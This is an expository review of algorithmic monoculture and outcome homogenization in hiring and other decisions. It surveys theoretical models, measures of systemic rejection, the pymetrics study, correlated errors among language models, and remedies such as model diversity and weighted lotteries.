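# Model diversity as a remedy for algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization

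## What goes wrong when many decision-makers share an algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on similarly built ones, to judge the same kind of case. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that every farm has planted. Hiring is the usual example. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) observes that many employers screen applicants with algorithms from the same few vendors. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) cites a 2021 estimate that three quarters of US employers use some automated screening tool, which could be anything from a keyword filter to a machine-learning model that scores interview answers.

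The opposite of monoculture is polyculture, in which decision-makers use different algorithms or their own judgment. Counting suppliers doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Screening products from different suppliers may reject the same good applicants because they were trained on the same data or built on the same foundation model (a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks). Building separate systems from common parts is called component sharing. Two models have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Model diversity is the degree to which the models in use make mistakes on different cases.

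Applicants risk outcome homogenization, the tendency of the same people or groups to get the same result, especially a bad one, from every decision-maker. The extreme case is systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Suppose that two employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, a quarter of the people who apply to both are rejected by both, but if they share an algorithm and a cutoff, half are. The quarter is the independence baseline, the rate of systemic rejection expected if each employer kept its rejection rate but decided independently. Real applicants experience systemic rejection, and Bommasani and colleagues found it to be more common than expected by chance.

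Sharing an algorithm carries three dangers, and they call for different remedies. A shared mistake happens in ordinary use, when the algorithm works as designed but, like every method, underrates some good applicants, and all its users pass over them. A shared shock happens when conditions change in a way the algorithm's makers did not foresee, and all its users start to err at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who described such a shock in credit scoring, where lenders' methods had converged and failed together when the economy turned. A shared outage happens when the vendor's service goes down and none of its clients can screen anyone. A backup supplier whose model misjudges exactly the same people would still fix an outage, but not a shared mistake.

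Early writers focused mainly on shocks. They assumed that sharing a better algorithm improves decisions in normal times but makes failures worse in abnormal ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether it really improves decisions in normal times.

### Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but unknown to them. A firm can make its own ranking of the candidates, with accuracy H, or use a vendor's ranking, with higher accuracy A. Both kinds of ranking contain errors. The errors in private rankings are independent, while every firm that uses the vendor gets the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. Candidates accept any offer. Social welfare is the total true value of the people hired.

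The assumptions about the ranking method are weak. The probability of each ranking must change smoothly with accuracy, the method must produce the true order when accuracy is extremely high, and greater accuracy must give a better top choice, even after some candidates have been removed. The result also depends on two further conditions.

*Preference for the first position.* Draw two rankings, π and σ, independently and with the same accuracy, and keep only the cases in which they put different people on top. The top person in π must still be better, on average, than the second person in π:

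E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Under this condition, a firm that hires second does better by making a new ranking of the remaining candidates than by hiring the runner-up on its rival's list. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee filling two posts. It should hire its top choice, meet again the next day, rank the remaining candidates afresh, and hire the new favorite.

*Preference for weaker competition* requires that a firm hiring second do better, on average, when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking and so left better candidates behind. Let σ be a ranking from the more accurate method, and let π and τ be rankings from the less accurate one, all drawn independently. The highest-ranked candidate left in π must be worth less, on average, after σ's top candidate is removed than after τ's top candidate is removed.

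Under Theorem 1, if both conditions hold, then for any private accuracy H there is a higher algorithm accuracy A at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet at that accuracy, social welfare would be higher if both firms ranked privately. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

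The proof considers what a firm should do when its rival already uses the algorithm. When A equals H, using the algorithm doesn't benefit a firm that hires first, and it harms a firm that hires second because of the preference for the first position. The firm would therefore rather rank privately. If A is high enough that the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm would rather use it, so at some accuracy in between the firm is indifferent between the two.

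At that point, total quality when both firms use the algorithm equals the value of a private first hire plus the value of a private second hire made behind a rival with the algorithm. Total quality would be higher if both firms ranked privately, because the first hire would be worth the same and the second would be worth more, since the rival would choose less accurately. If A rises very slightly further, each firm strictly gains by using the algorithm, but total quality remains lower than under private ranking because the shortfall changes continuously. When the rival ranks privately, its choice is independent of both the algorithm's list and the firm's own, so the firm always does better with the more accurate list.

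All of this concerns the case where every buyer receives the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan do not discuss foundation models, and two systems built on the same foundation model can rank the same applicants differently.

### A worked example

In the Mallows model, a standard model of rankings with errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by an accuracy parameter φ. With three candidates worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and private rankings with φ = 2, the true order has probability 8/21. The two orders with one wrong pair have probability 4/21 each, the two with two wrong pairs have 2/21 each, and the complete reversal has 1/21. A private ranking therefore puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, compared with 60% for an algorithm with φ = 2.2.

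The expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over going first and going second, comes out as follows.

| | Rival ranks privately | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks privately | 0.6207 | 0.6135 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.6408 | 0.6194 |

The firm does better with the algorithm in either column, so both firms adopt it. Each ends up with 0.6194 when it could have had 0.6207.

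The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms switch to the algorithm, the expected value of the first hire rises from 0.714 to 0.739, but that of the second falls from 0.527 to 0.500. The second firm now hires whoever ranks second on the shared list. In this example, that candidate's expected value is exactly 0.5 however accurate the algorithm is, because the best and worst candidates are equally likely to rank second. With a private ranking, the second firm would have assessed the two remaining candidates independently.

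The loss is about 0.2%. With private accuracy fixed at 2, it occurs only when the algorithm's φ is between roughly 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own ranking. Above it, both firms are better off sharing the algorithm than using two private rankings. The total in the example is highest when only one firm uses the algorithm (1.254, compared with 1.241 for two private rankings and 1.239 when both use the algorithm), but neither firm wants to be the one without it.

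### How far the theorem reaches

Under the Mallows model, both conditions hold for any set of candidate values, but Kleinberg and Raghavan report that they can fail under other models of error. In a random utility model, a firm ranks candidates by true value plus random noise. With three candidates, both conditions hold for Gaussian and Laplacian noise. With 15 candidates whose values follow a uniform distribution, Laplacian noise can violate the preference for the first position. A firm hiring second may then do better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

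Under the Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking has no effect. The model builds a ranking from the top down, drawing each name with a probability that depends on the values of the remaining candidates. After the first firm hires someone, the next name on the shared list has the same distribution as the top remaining name on a newly drawn list, so a firm should use the most accurate ranking available.

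In the worked examples where sharing an algorithm does harm, the harm is small. With three candidates, values drawn from a uniform distribution centered on zero, and Gaussian noise, Kleinberg and Raghavan find that sharing the algorithm reduces social welfare by about 4% at some accuracy levels. With three firms and four candidates under the Mallows model, each firm's utility is about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They leave open whether the theorem holds in general for three or more firms.

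Kleinberg and Raghavan also construct cases in which the best achievable welfare is positive but the actual outcome is negative, since a bad hire may cost more than it brings in. They advise caution about the largest losses under the Mallows model, however, because it doesn't account for how far apart candidates are and can swap a brilliant applicant with a hopeless one as easily as two near-equals. Their theorem shows that a more accurate common algorithm need not improve ordinary decisions, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss in any particular market.

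### Many firms and many applicants

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large labor market with a very large pool of applicants, many firms of equal size, and fewer jobs than applicants. All firms agree on what makes a good applicant, but each sees only an estimate equal to the applicant's true value plus noise. Under monoculture, all firms share the same estimate of a given applicant, while under polyculture each firm draws its own. Applicants' preferences over firms are uniformly random.

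The outcome is a stable matching, meaning that no applicant and firm would both rather have each other than what they got. In this model, all firms set the same cutoff and make offers to everyone whose estimate clears it, and applicants take the offer they like best. So an applicant gets a job under monoculture if their one shared estimate clears the cutoff, and under polyculture if the highest of their many estimates does. Because polyculture gives applicants more chances to clear the cutoff while the number of jobs stays the same, its cutoff is higher.

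Peng and Garg prove that picking people by their highest score can reward ability rather than luck. If the noise in the scores is light-tailed, as Gaussian noise is, or has a fixed upper limit, the largest of many draws is nearly the same for everyone. If every student takes fifty tests, each student's best score will be close to true ability plus the largest plausible stroke of luck, so ability decides the order. As the number of firms grows, firms under polyculture therefore hire almost exactly the best applicants, however inaccurate each firm is on its own. Under monoculture, the errors are the same whether there are five firms or five hundred. This is the effect Kleinberg and Raghavan found, but it is much larger and no longer depends on a near tie in accuracy.

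Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove the opposite result for long-tailed noise, in which rare but enormous overestimates occur. Formally, noise X is long-tailed if, for any fixed d, the probability that X exceeds x + d, given that it exceeds x, approaches 1 as x grows. With many colleges and a limited number of places, nearly all cutoffs must be very high, since otherwise too many applicants would clear at least one of them. Only an enormous overestimate gets an applicant past such a cutoff, and one that large would usually have got a somewhat weaker applicant past it too. In the limit, true quality has no effect and everyone has the same chance of a place, so with 1,000 places for 2,000 applicants, each has one chance in two. Exponential noise lies between the two regimes, and in Peng and Garg's simulations adding colleges then made little difference.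 Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures which kind of error real recruiters make.

Applicants may view monoculture differently from firms. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm under monoculture clears it at all of them, so every successful applicant gets their first choice. Under polyculture, successful applicants often settle for a lower choice. The first-choice result requires preferences to be spread evenly across firms, because few applicants can get their first choice if everyone wants the same employer. But in simulations with 1,000 applicants and ten firms, monoculture still gave successful applicants better matches on average when their preferences overlapped. However, many strong applicants who would almost certainly find a job under polyculture face a real chance of finding none under monoculture, because a single bad estimate counts against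 them at every firm.

The same number of people are left without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm, because the number of jobs is the same. The result differs from the two-employer example at the start of this section because that example held the cutoffs fixed. When cutoffs are fixed, sharing an algorithm raises systemic rejection. When employers have a set number of posts to fill, they lower the cutoff until the posts are full, and sharing changes who is left out. An employer screening for interviews may resemble either case, depending on whether it wants everyone above a standard or a shortlist of twenty.

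Polyculture also favors people who apply widely, since each application gives them another chance, whereas under monoculture an extra application adds nothing to the chance of getting a job. Peng and Garg point to US college admissions, where students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. When some applicants send many more applications than others, weaker applicants who apply widely displace stronger ones who don't, and polyculture loses part of its advantage in finding talent. Inequality may also grow if decision-makers agree more closely about one group than about another, according to *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), although it also finds that closer agreement makes outcomes more efficient for applicants, even when there are few decision-makers.

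The comparison also overstates the advantage of polyculture by assuming that separate evaluators err independently. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) call this assumption implausible in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Hiring managers at different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, and different algorithms are trained on overlapping data and evaluate the same résumés. The more correlated the errors are, the less polyculture gains from having many evaluators. They add that an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of several models, could in principle do as well as polyculture.

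### How much firms can lose when they choose freely

Peng and Garg compare a market in which every firm must share a ranking with one in which no firm may, but real employers can often choose whether to share one. Economists use the price of anarchy to measure the welfare lost when firms make such choices themselves. It is the highest social welfare that any combination of choices could produce, divided by the welfare at equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its choice alone. A value of 1 means no welfare is lost. In the worked example above, it is 1.254 divided by 1.239, or about 1.01.

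A 2025 paper generalizes Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to any number of firms and a menu of shared and private rankings. It proves that the price of anarchy is at most 2 if candidates' values are never negative and every ranking on the menu is at least as likely to put the better of two candidates ahead as behind, whatever the positions of the others. The Mallows model and independent Gaussian or Laplacian noise both satisfy the condition on rankings. Without that condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The bound of 2 cannot be lowered, because the price of anarchy approaches 2 in some contrived markets as the number of firms grows, though firms in those markets choose between two shared rankings and have no private ones.

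Hedden and Raghavan cite this bound rather than prove their own. They argue from it that the option to share an algorithm can do only modest damage, since a firm that would gain from independent information will obtain it. But the bound allows a loss of half the achievable quality, which is more than modest, although they add that the loss is usually much smaller. A more serious problem is that the bound compares outcomes only with the best use of the available rankings. If every vendor sells the same list and no employer can afford to make its own, the price of anarchy is exactly 1, however poor the list. Welfare here also counts only the quality of the people hired, so the bound does not limit the harm to an applicant whom the shared ranking wrongly puts last.

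Baek and colleagues instead prove a result about firms that already share one algorithm and must choose whom to interview within a limited capacity. The algorithm gives each applicant a probability of passing an interview, and welfare is the number of people hired. Suppose two firms can each interview a fifth of the applicants, the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each applicant would pass at both firms or at neither. If both firms interview the top fifth, 18% of applicants get hired. At equilibrium, the firms divide the top two fifths between them, and 32% of applicants get hired.

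In this model the price of anarchy tends to 1 as the number of firms grows or as interview capacity shrinks, and it stayed below 1.15 in all of Baek and colleagues' numerical tests, which used evenly spread scores. This shows that firms with identical scores need not pursue the same people. It does not show whether a shared algorithm is better or worse than separate ones, because Baek and colleagues do not compare monoculture with polyculture. To spread out, a firm must also know how many rivals are interviewing each applicant. It would learn this too slowly from its own hiring records, since even a simple choice between two pools of applicants can take hundreds of observations to settle. Baek and colleagues conclude that the hiring platform would have to supply the information.

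## Measuring whether the same people are rejected everywhere

To find out whether employers really do reject the same people, researchers need to know what several employers decided about each applicant, and they need something to compare the result with. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that divides the observed rate of systemic rejection by the independence baseline:

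ratio = (share of people whom every decision-maker rejects) / (product of the decision-makers' rejection rates)

The ratio is 1 when employers decide independently. Suppose two employers screen the same applicants and each rejects 40% of them. If their decisions were independent, 16% of applicants (0.4 × 0.4) would be rejected by both. If 28% are rejected by both, the ratio is 28/16, or 1.75, so systemic rejection is 75% more common than expected under independence.

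Bommasani and colleagues preferred a ratio to a simple difference so they could compare settings with different failure rates. The ratio does this poorly because its maximum depends on the rejection rate. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants independently, 16% of applicants are rejected by both. The overlap can be at most 40%, so the ratio cannot exceed 40/16, or 2.5. If each rejects 90%, the expected overlap under independence is already 81%, so the ratio cannot exceed 90/81, or 1.11. The last column below gives the ratio when the overlap is halfway between independence and complete agreement.

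| Each employer rejects | Both reject, if independent | Highest possible ratio | Ratio at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 16% | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 60% | 36% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 81% | 1.11 | 1.06 |

The highest possible ratio also depends on the number of decision-makers. With ten employers who each reject 40% of applicants, it is about 3,800. A comparison of two markets should therefore include the observed rate and the baseline as well as the ratio.

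The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Where the right answer is known, researchers can count mistakes alone. Hiring records rarely show who would have done the job well, so researchers count all rejections, and the ratio also rises when employers agree for good reasons. Suppose half of the applicants lack a skill that both employers need. Each employer, deciding independently, rejects 75% of those applicants and 5% of the rest. Each rejects 40% overall, and both reject about 28%. The ratio is nearly the same as in the first example, although these employers share no algorithm, data or vendor.

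*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement found between models depends heavily on the baseline. Earlier studies of language models had treated all test questions as equally hard. When Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models are alike, a mistake they share makes the question look hard instead of counting as excess agreement. In a test on income data, 40 closely related models showed no excess agreement until Jo and colleagues added other kinds of model to the comparison. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. An analyst therefore has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as legitimate,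 and should check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

### Experiments with shared data and shared models

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues used their ratio to test whether sharing components homogenizes outcomes, counting wrong predictions rather than rejections. In all but the text experiments, the models predicted different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The tasks in the text experiments had no people in common.

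One set of experiments compared models trained on the same sample of people with models each trained on a separate sample of the same population. The data came from a US census survey, German credit records and a study of law students. Sharing the sample usually made outcomes more homogeneous, though the effect faded as the samples grew. The models' error rates were almost identical either way, so testing each model's accuracy separately would not have revealed the increase in homogeneity.

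The census experiments showed more homogenization for individuals than for racial groups. To see how this can happen, suppose there are two groups of two people, and two models fail the same person in each group. Each model fails half of the people. If the failures were independent, a quarter of the people would be failed by both models, but here half are. The ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is therefore 2 for individuals. For groups it is 1, because each model fails half of each group. An audit that only compares groups would miss the two people whom both models failed.

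The experiments with foundation models gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, either from scratch or by adapting CLIP, a foundation model for images. They expected the models built on CLIP to fail on the same people more often, but the models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous. One explanation they offer is that models trained only on the celebrity photographs learned patterns peculiar to that collection, while CLIP was trained on a much broader set of images.

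The method of adaptation also mattered. Leaving CLIP unchanged and training a simple classifier on its output gave more homogeneous results than retraining the whole model. The same was true of RoBERTa, a foundation model for text, though that experiment included no models trained from scratch. The paper therefore doesn't show that sharing a foundation model reliably homogenizes outcomes. CLIP dates from 2021 and RoBERTa from 2019, and the results may not carry over to the much larger models now in use.

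*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems for recognizing speech, facial emotion and the sentiment of text. In all 11 datasets, the three systems compared failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, the baseline, but they all failed on 12.9%. Difficult cases explain part of such results. In a separate test on images of skin lesions, two models failed together no more often than the baseline on images that two dermatologists had both diagnosed correctly. The dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models', so a rate of shared failure well above the baseline is not by itself evidence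 that algorithms are the cause.

### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues, follows real applicants across many employers. The data came from the vendor pymetrics, whose clients sent applicants to its website to play short games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

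For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the study, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation, and on average 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, because a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to read those the model had not recommended. The researchers do not know whom the employers interviewed or hired.

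Forty-two models served more than one employer, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Most of the overlap in outcomes therefore came from different models that one vendor had built the same way and that used the same game results, so the study is mainly about component sharing.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Bommasani and colleagues used the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to in order to calculate a baseline, the rate expected if rejections were independent. The observed rate was higher than this baseline at every number of applications. As a rough version of the calculation, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them (0.418⁴), as would 0.02% of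 those who applied to ten (0.418¹⁰). The observed rates are about three times and over 200 times as high. The estimate for ten applications rests on few people. Roughly 84% of applicants applied only once, and 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% of them is about 20 people.

Applicants also have little reason to continue once they get a good job, so those who make ten applications may include unusually many who kept being rejected. This would raise the observed rate of systemic rejection even if the models decided independently.

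A simulation in the same study largely avoids that problem because it starts from a random sample of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the scores that 939 people would have received from 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every kind of job, the researchers then limited each person to models linked through shared applicants to the ones that person had actually faced, about 145 on average, and drew from these at random. It took 25 applications to bring systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with the 10 it would take if rejections were independent.

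The study also checked for adverse impact by race, using the test that US regulators apply. A group faces adverse impact when its selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions together, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which is within the four-fifths limit. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. These figures cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race.

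### Did the shared vendor cause it?

The study gives good evidence that someone who failed with one pymetrics model was unusually likely to fail with another. It does not establish that a market with several vendors would have treated these people better. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, "There is no causal evidence in our paper."

The games may account for much of the effect. Pymetrics reused an applicant's results for any application in the next 330 days, so someone who played badly because of illness or a poor internet connection would have applied to every employer with the same bad results during that time. Using different models might then have made little difference, while letting applicants replay the games might have helped a great deal. Comparing people who replayed the games with people who did not would help separate the effect of reused results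 from the effect of the models.

Another possibility is that some applicants were weaker candidates. Bommasani and colleagues have no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Their simulation shows that no one in the sample was unacceptable to every model, but someone suited to warehouse work may still be a poor candidate for every finance job they apply for. Separate vendors might have rejected that person just as often.

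Bommasani and colleagues compared their result with a field experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection in that experiment was close to the rate expected if employers' decisions were independent. Among fictitious applicants with two applications, for instance, 58.2% heard back from neither employer, compared with the expected 57.7%. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess systemic rejection in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of screening by a single provider.

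The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing apart from the traits they wanted to study, such as race, gender and age. Real applicants differ in skill and experience, and employers who share nothing may still agree about those differences, so the experiment removed most of what employers could have agreed on. It also didn't usually send the same résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés as belonging to one person if they matched on name and certain other traits. The near-independence in this data shows that the companies did not consistently favor or reject the same combinations of those traits, but it is little evidence of how often they would all have rejected the same real person. A stronger test would follow comparable real applicants through some employers that share a vendor and others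 that do not.

### Is rejection by everyone a distinct wrong?

Even a clear causal result would not show how much harm systemic rejection does. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself, but becomes one when the same algorithm or several algorithms based on the same data arbitrarily exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities.

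*Picking on the Same Person*, which Creel co-wrote, explains why rejecting the same person everywhere can be wrong by drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that in a just society people relate to one another as equals. A person can miss out on one job or loan and still take part in society on equal terms, but someone shut out of all work, credit or education cannot. On this view, the harm is most severe when a person has no opportunities left, which is why the measure counts only people whom everyone rejects. The paper accepts that some universal rejections are justified, such as those of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam, and that losing most opportunities may sometimes be harm enough.

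Toups and colleagues give an example with three companies and ten excellent candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, no company accepts those two. If each company wrongly rejects a different two, everyone is accepted by at least one company, even though each company still wrongly rejects 20% of the candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan object that arguments of this kind overlook the number of jobs. If the three companies have two jobs each, four of the ten candidates will end up without one, no matter whom the companies reject. A candidate rejected by one company can also be hired by another, since the runner-up on a shared list can still get the next company's job.

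Hedden and Raghavan similarly conclude that the risk of a whole social group being shut out could be higher with a shared algorithm or with polyculture, depending on how the algorithms treat the group. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to share the same bias. But people can lose out under polyculture without any such bias. If each firm has one post and a different favorite, a person whom every firm ranks second may get nothing.

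Their reply refutes the claim that sharing an algorithm must leave more people without work when the number of jobs is fixed. It is weaker against the claim that being shut out by a single judgment is a distinct wrong. With a shared algorithm, one mistaken assessment can be decisive at every firm, whereas an unsuccessful applicant under polyculture has at least been assessed several times. The person whom everyone ranks second also has reason to feel unlucky, but did not lose every job because of the same mistake.

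### Loans, products and long searches

The fixed-jobs reply applies less well when the number of successful applicants can change. Hedden and Raghavan argue that lending resembles hiring because lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only limited debt. That would be right if lenders relaxed their standards until they had lent all their money, but a lender may instead approve everyone above a fixed score and invest the rest elsewhere. If two such lenders each decline 40% of applicants, 16% get no loan when the lenders decide independently, and 40% get none when they share a score and a cutoff. The extra loans are not all beneficial, since some go to borrowers whom one lender has overrated and who will struggle to repay.

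Some products have no limit on how many people they can serve. A voice assistant can learn to understand one more speaker without taking anything away from the others. If every assistant on the market fails to understand the same speaker, that person has no assistant that works for them, and no one else benefits.

A count of jobless people also misses some harms in hiring. The number of jobs doesn't determine how many people get an interview, or how many applications they must send to get one. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model, and about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% would have got none. The simulation does not account for whether the applicants suited the job.

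Creel holds that people have had a chance at a job only if a human recruiter considers their application. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a sports team that misses the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. They think passing the first screen is usually worth little to someone who does not get the job, beyond some encouragement and interview practice. But their argument leaves out the harm of delay to someone who eventually gets a job. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that links long unemployment to money trouble, poorer health and fewer interviews later.

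The same unemployment rate can also result from very different careers. Suppose 100 people compete each year for 90 one-year jobs. Over ten years, the same ten people might never work, or each person might be out of work for one year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would make the first outcome more likely, because any decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent performance. They add that polyculture could also leave the same people jobless every year, especially if many separate judgments together identified the weakest candidates accurately. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the pymetrics models did not respond to credentials as their argument assumes. They scored people only on game results, so an applicant who gained a new qualification would have received the same score from the same model.

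## Choosing a way to make decisions less alike

An employer that wants its mistakes to differ from its rivals' can buy a different model, make some decisions at random, or ask its vendor to train models that rarely fail on the same people. It can also give applicants another way to be considered, or pool several models, which makes mistakes rarer but does not spread them across more people.

### Using different models

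The value of buying from another supplier depends on how differently the two models err. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined how 349 language models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard answered multiple-choice questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

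Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Using different models can still help. In the simulated market described earlier, where firms picked language models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If every firm had used the same model, they would all have interviewed the same 25% of applicants, and the other 75% would have got no interview.

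More diverse models can be less accurate, however. In another simulation, 15 firms each hired one person from 30 applicants whom the researchers had rated by hand. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each AI company. These models were more alike than randomly chosen ones but also more accurate.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and later studies conflict on whether language models are converging. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares what models select from a text with what readers mark in it. The agreement score between two models rose from 0.056 for 2024 models to 0.178 for 2026 models, or from 1.4 to 4.4 times the agreement between two readers.

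*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a mixed trend in models' answers to open-ended questions. The study took one model a year from each of five families and compared their answers on 25 measures. Between 2024 and 2026, 21 measures changed significantly, and the models grew less alike on 14 of them. Some of the largest changes were in how models begin and end an answer and in how varied their vocabulary is. But the models moved 10% closer together on a standard measure of overall meaning.

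Models that differ in style can still make the same errors. Suppose two models assess an applicant who spent two years out of work. One writes bullet points and ends with an offer of further help, while the other writes a single plain paragraph. A measure of style would rate them as very different, but if both count the gap against her, she loses both interviews. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) measured errors on questions about writing systems and found that four language models erred in the same direction, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. This result covers one narrow subject at one point in time, so it does not establish a trend.

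### What predicts shared failure

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a difference in ordinary answers that does predict shared errors. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured the distance between answers with a file-compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and C(xy) that of two answers joined together, the distance is

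NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

When two answers share many patterns, the program can reuse those patterns, so the distance is small. Tieman and Markou then scrambled each answer and measured the distance again. They removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled text could explain, which left only differences in how the text was ordered.

They compared these distances with the models' wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, adjusting for how often the other models chose each question's wrong answers. Pairs that were further apart shared fewer failures on all ten benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared failures.

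A buyer can run this test without seeing inside a model or knowing any right answers, so it could help draw up a shortlist. But the association is weak, and without the scrambling step it was slightly reversed. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether choosing distant models makes a group of models more reliable.

Using models from different families does not guarantee independent errors either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had one model judge factual claims while other models proposed and audited findings from the same evidence. The audited verdicts were no more independent of the judge's errors when the auditor came from another family.

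Adding a second model costs money, takes staff time, and may reduce accuracy. The purchase has failed if the new model rejects mostly the same good applicants as the old one. Buyers can check for this by testing both models on past cases before signing a contract.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

Random selection can make employers' decisions differ even when they all use the same scores. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose a weighted lottery. They build on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have claims of different strengths to the same good. A stronger claim should bring a better chance without leaving people with weaker claims no chance. In the simplest version, a person's chance in each draw is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all claims still in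 the draw.

Suppose that three applicants have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that five employers can each interview one of them. If every employer picks the top scorer, one applicant gets all five interviews. If each employer instead runs its own lottery weighted by score, the applicants' chances of getting no interview are 3%, 17% and 33%, but the average score of an interviewed applicant falls from 0.5 to 0.38. The draws must be separate, because if a vendor drew once and sent every employer the same winner, one person would again get all the interviews.

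Hedden and Raghavan object that job candidates are not equally deserving. Fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim, and they point out that Broome offers no real argument against this. They add that even if a weighted lottery were ideal, a system that used more chance would not always be closer to it. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the stronger one the job outright comes closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

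The objection is strong against a lottery among all applicants, but weaker against one limited to applicants whom the scores cannot reliably tell apart. Jain and colleagues report that in a census dataset used to predict income, 95% of people have recorded characteristics that appear among both high and low earners. If scores are typically off by 0.05, an applicant who scores 0.71 has not shown more merit than one who scores 0.70. An employer could therefore interview everyone clearly above the cutoff and draw lots among those close to it.

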